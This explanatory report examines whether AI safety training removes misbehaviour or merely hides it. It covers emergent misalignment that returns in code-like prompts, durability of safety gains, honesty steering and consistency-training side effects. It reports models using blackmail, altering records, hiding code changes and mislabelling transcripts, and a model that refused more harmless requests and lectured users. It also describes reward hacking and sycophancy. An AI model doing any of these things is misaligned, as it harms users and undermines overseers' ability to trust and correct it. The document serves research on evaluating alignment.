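Even a model that never recognizes a test may have learned to behave well only in situations like those in the tests. A version of this problem appeared before chatbots, in work on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that methods for removing gender bias from embeddings mostly hid the bias from the usual measure and left much of it in the relations between words. In 2024, Deeb and Roger tested unlearning, which is training meant to delete particular knowledge from a language model, and found that much of the knowledge came back after further training on other facts of the same kind.

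Dubiński and colleagues tested whether emergent misalignment can remain hidden after attempts to remove it. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with undisclosed security flaws, can begin to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers tried several remedies, then asked the same questions with and without features that resembled the bad training data.

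One remedy was to mix the flawed code with ordinary helpful conversations. When code made up 20 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions. When the prompt asked for answers in a format resembling code, 22.3 percent were misaligned. Another remedy was to train on the flawed code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. The standard questions again produced almost no misaligned answers, and the model's TruthfulQA score hardly differed from the original model's. With the code-like format, 0.41 percent of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard questions.

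The researchers emphasize that the second remedy left some misbehavior, but the difference between the two remedies is at least as important. Both models passed the standard test, but in the other format one misbehaved in more than a fifth of its answers and the other in fewer than one in 200. The standard questions couldn't distinguish a problem that training had nearly eliminated from one it had only confined to certain contexts.

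Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behavior look requested, so that the model is less likely to learn to behave badly in general. It too worked on standard questions, but misbehavior returned when a test prompt contained the same instruction. How much returned depended on the training. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time after training on another model's responses, compared with 11.6 percent after training on its own. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1 percent when the training data included written reasoning, compared with 18.4 percent in an earlier run without it. These experiments were small, used deliberately bad data, and did not include reinforcement learning.

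Testing in contexts that resemble the original bad data is therefore a useful check for suppression, but the developer must know what that data was. A developer who doesn't know that flawed code caused the problem has no particular reason to ask questions about history or relationships formatted as a program.

Another check is to keep training the model for a different purpose and see whether the safety gain lasts. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools, in which legitimate requests could still lead to harm. After further training for helpfulness, 84 percent of the gain from safety training remained. The researchers had expected to lose most of it, because earlier work on chat had found that even harmless fine-tuning can erode safety. A change that survives such training is more than a superficial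 habit of refusing, at least when the risk is accidental harm from legitimate requests. The experiment doesn't show how well the gain would survive training meant to undo it.

A developer can also briefly train the model on the unwanted behavior and see how quickly it returns, but the result means little without a control. Suppose safety training reduced a behavior from 40 to 2 percent, and brief retraining brings it back to 30. If a comparable model that never had the behavior also reaches 30 percent after the same training, that training was enough to teach the behavior from nothing. If the comparison model reaches only 5 percent, the safety-trained model had evidently kept something that made relearning easier.

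Safety training did change the model's behavior. Before the retraining, the model misbehaved 2 percent of the time instead of 40, and its users benefited from that. But the second result shows that the training had not removed the tendency to misbehave. If a company runs a model on its own servers and nobody else can retrain it, a fragile change may be enough, as long as ordinary use doesn't bring the behavior back. If anyone can download and retrain the model, the safety claim must also cover how hard the change is to reverse. The same applies to dangerous knowledge, because a model can stop volunteering information that it still has.

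Some researchers argue that safety training generally changes what models say but leaves their internal representations mostly unchanged. Ulurmak and Kurban treat this as a hypothesis that depends on the model and intervention. Examining a model's internals can't easily settle the question, because a model can contain information about a behavior without still tending toward it, just as a person can know how to pick a lock without being inclined to burglary.

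### Honesty gains that transferred

Steering produced the clearest case of a gain that held across very different tests. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake at work and a user asks about it. They recorded the model's internal activity during honest and dishonest answers and found the direction that best separated the two. They then pushed the activity toward the honest side as the model wrote, without changing its weights.

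They then ran MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. One version of the method applies the same push at every step as the model writes. The other two intervene only when the activity falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. One of these moves the activity to a fixed target, and the other reflects it across the boundary.

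| Steering | MASK honesty score | MMLU, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Equal push | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Fixed target | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Reflection | 75.5% | 78.9% |

The researchers chose the strength and position of the steering using their own scenarios, so MASK was a held-out benchmark. The gains were largest on questions about well-known facts and facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller on less familiar material such as statistics. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, also improved.

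Reflection gives the most convincing evidence, although its score is the lowest of the three. It closed 47 percent of the headroom and lowered general knowledge by about 3 points. The fixed target added almost 6 points on MASK but lowered the MMLU score by 16. Since evasive answers raise the MASK score, a model that has become less able to follow instructions might look more honest.

The same concern applies to the next test, the game Among Us, in which impostors lie to the other players. When the researchers steered only the impostors toward honesty, the other players' share of wins rose from 49 percent to 95 percent with the fixed target and to 80 percent with reflection. Impostors could also lose more often because steering made them worse at the game. Herbster and colleagues say that neither version measurably reduced capability, but their own MMLU result for the fixed target contradicts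 this, so the increase to 80 percent is safer to rely on.

A third test used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a particular behavior. An investigating model uncovered the behavior in 83 to 91 percent of cases when it could steer the target toward honesty, compared with 42 to 44 percent when it couldn't. These tests share neither a format nor a scoring rule with MASK, so skill at MASK's questions can't explain why the results agree. Something fairly general about honesty must have changed while the steering was on. The results don't show which training method would make the same change last.

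The last experiment shows where the transfer stopped. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice to produce emergent misalignment, then steered the model toward honesty.

| | MASK honesty score | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3% | 0% |
| After risky financial advice | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| Then steered, fixed target | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| Then steered, reflection | 74.6% | 20.8% |

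Honesty rose well above its original level, but more than half of the misaligned answers remained. Because a model can be honest and still give harmful advice, a developer who saw the damage appear and then disappear on MASK might have wrongly concluded that the model was repaired.

Honesty can improve in some ways and worsen in others between versions of a model. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to state falsehoods that it judges to be fairly harmless. But it is also less likely than previous models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task, so it would be inaccurate to call it simply more honest or less honest.

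### Side effects on other failures

Training that reduces one failure can make another worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) examines this for consistency training, which teaches a model to respond similarly to related prompts or to agree with its own answers. Developers like it because it needs few or no human labels. Africa and Mani deliberately gave open models one of four failures, then applied seven versions of the training.

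The first column of figures below covers all the methods. The other two give the average change for the methods that train a model to ignore a misleading cue in the prompt. These methods train the model to match either the internal activity or the written answer it produces without the cue.

| Failure | Runs in which it became less common | Matching internal activity | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
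| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Reliance on false patterns in the data | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

The rise in sycophancy is surprising, since a model that ignores the user's opinion should be less sycophantic. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic, so the answers used as targets were often sycophantic too. Earlier studies had started from ordinary models, whose answers are mostly sound when the prompt contains no misleading cue. The starting point also affected the other methods. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models and fell by 0.2 points in instruction-tuned versions, so the danger is greatest for developers who apply consistency training early.

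As a control, the researchers fine-tuned models on their own answers without comparing, selecting or revising them. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy by 0.7, so some of the benefit for reward hacking came from retraining on the model's own answers. Sycophancy rose only when the method also chose or revised those answers, and it rose by 7.8 points when the model rewrote its first draft.

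These figures compare different models, each with its own artificial failure. They show that one method can have opposite effects on two failures, but not that fixing reward hacking makes the same model sycophantic. The closest evidence of a side effect within a model is from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. The average score for complying with these requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The paper's main text treats this as a loss of safety, but its appendix is inconsistent about whether a high score is good or bad, so the result needs checking.

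Released models show smaller trade-offs of the same kind. Anthropic reports that in one set of coding tests on computer security, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. Its sycophancy fell markedly, but it became slightly more likely to discourage or lecture users, which a test that measured only agreement with users would have missed.

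Progress on a well-known test may also leave related failures in place. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports substantial progress on scenarios the blog had published earlier, in which models resorted to blackmail. It also describes new cases of agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript or coached a person standing in for them. The blackmail scenarios had been public for some time, so developers could train against them directly. To claim that their models had stopped acting against users' instructions, developers would need to test them in new scenarios involving harmful acts other than blackmail.
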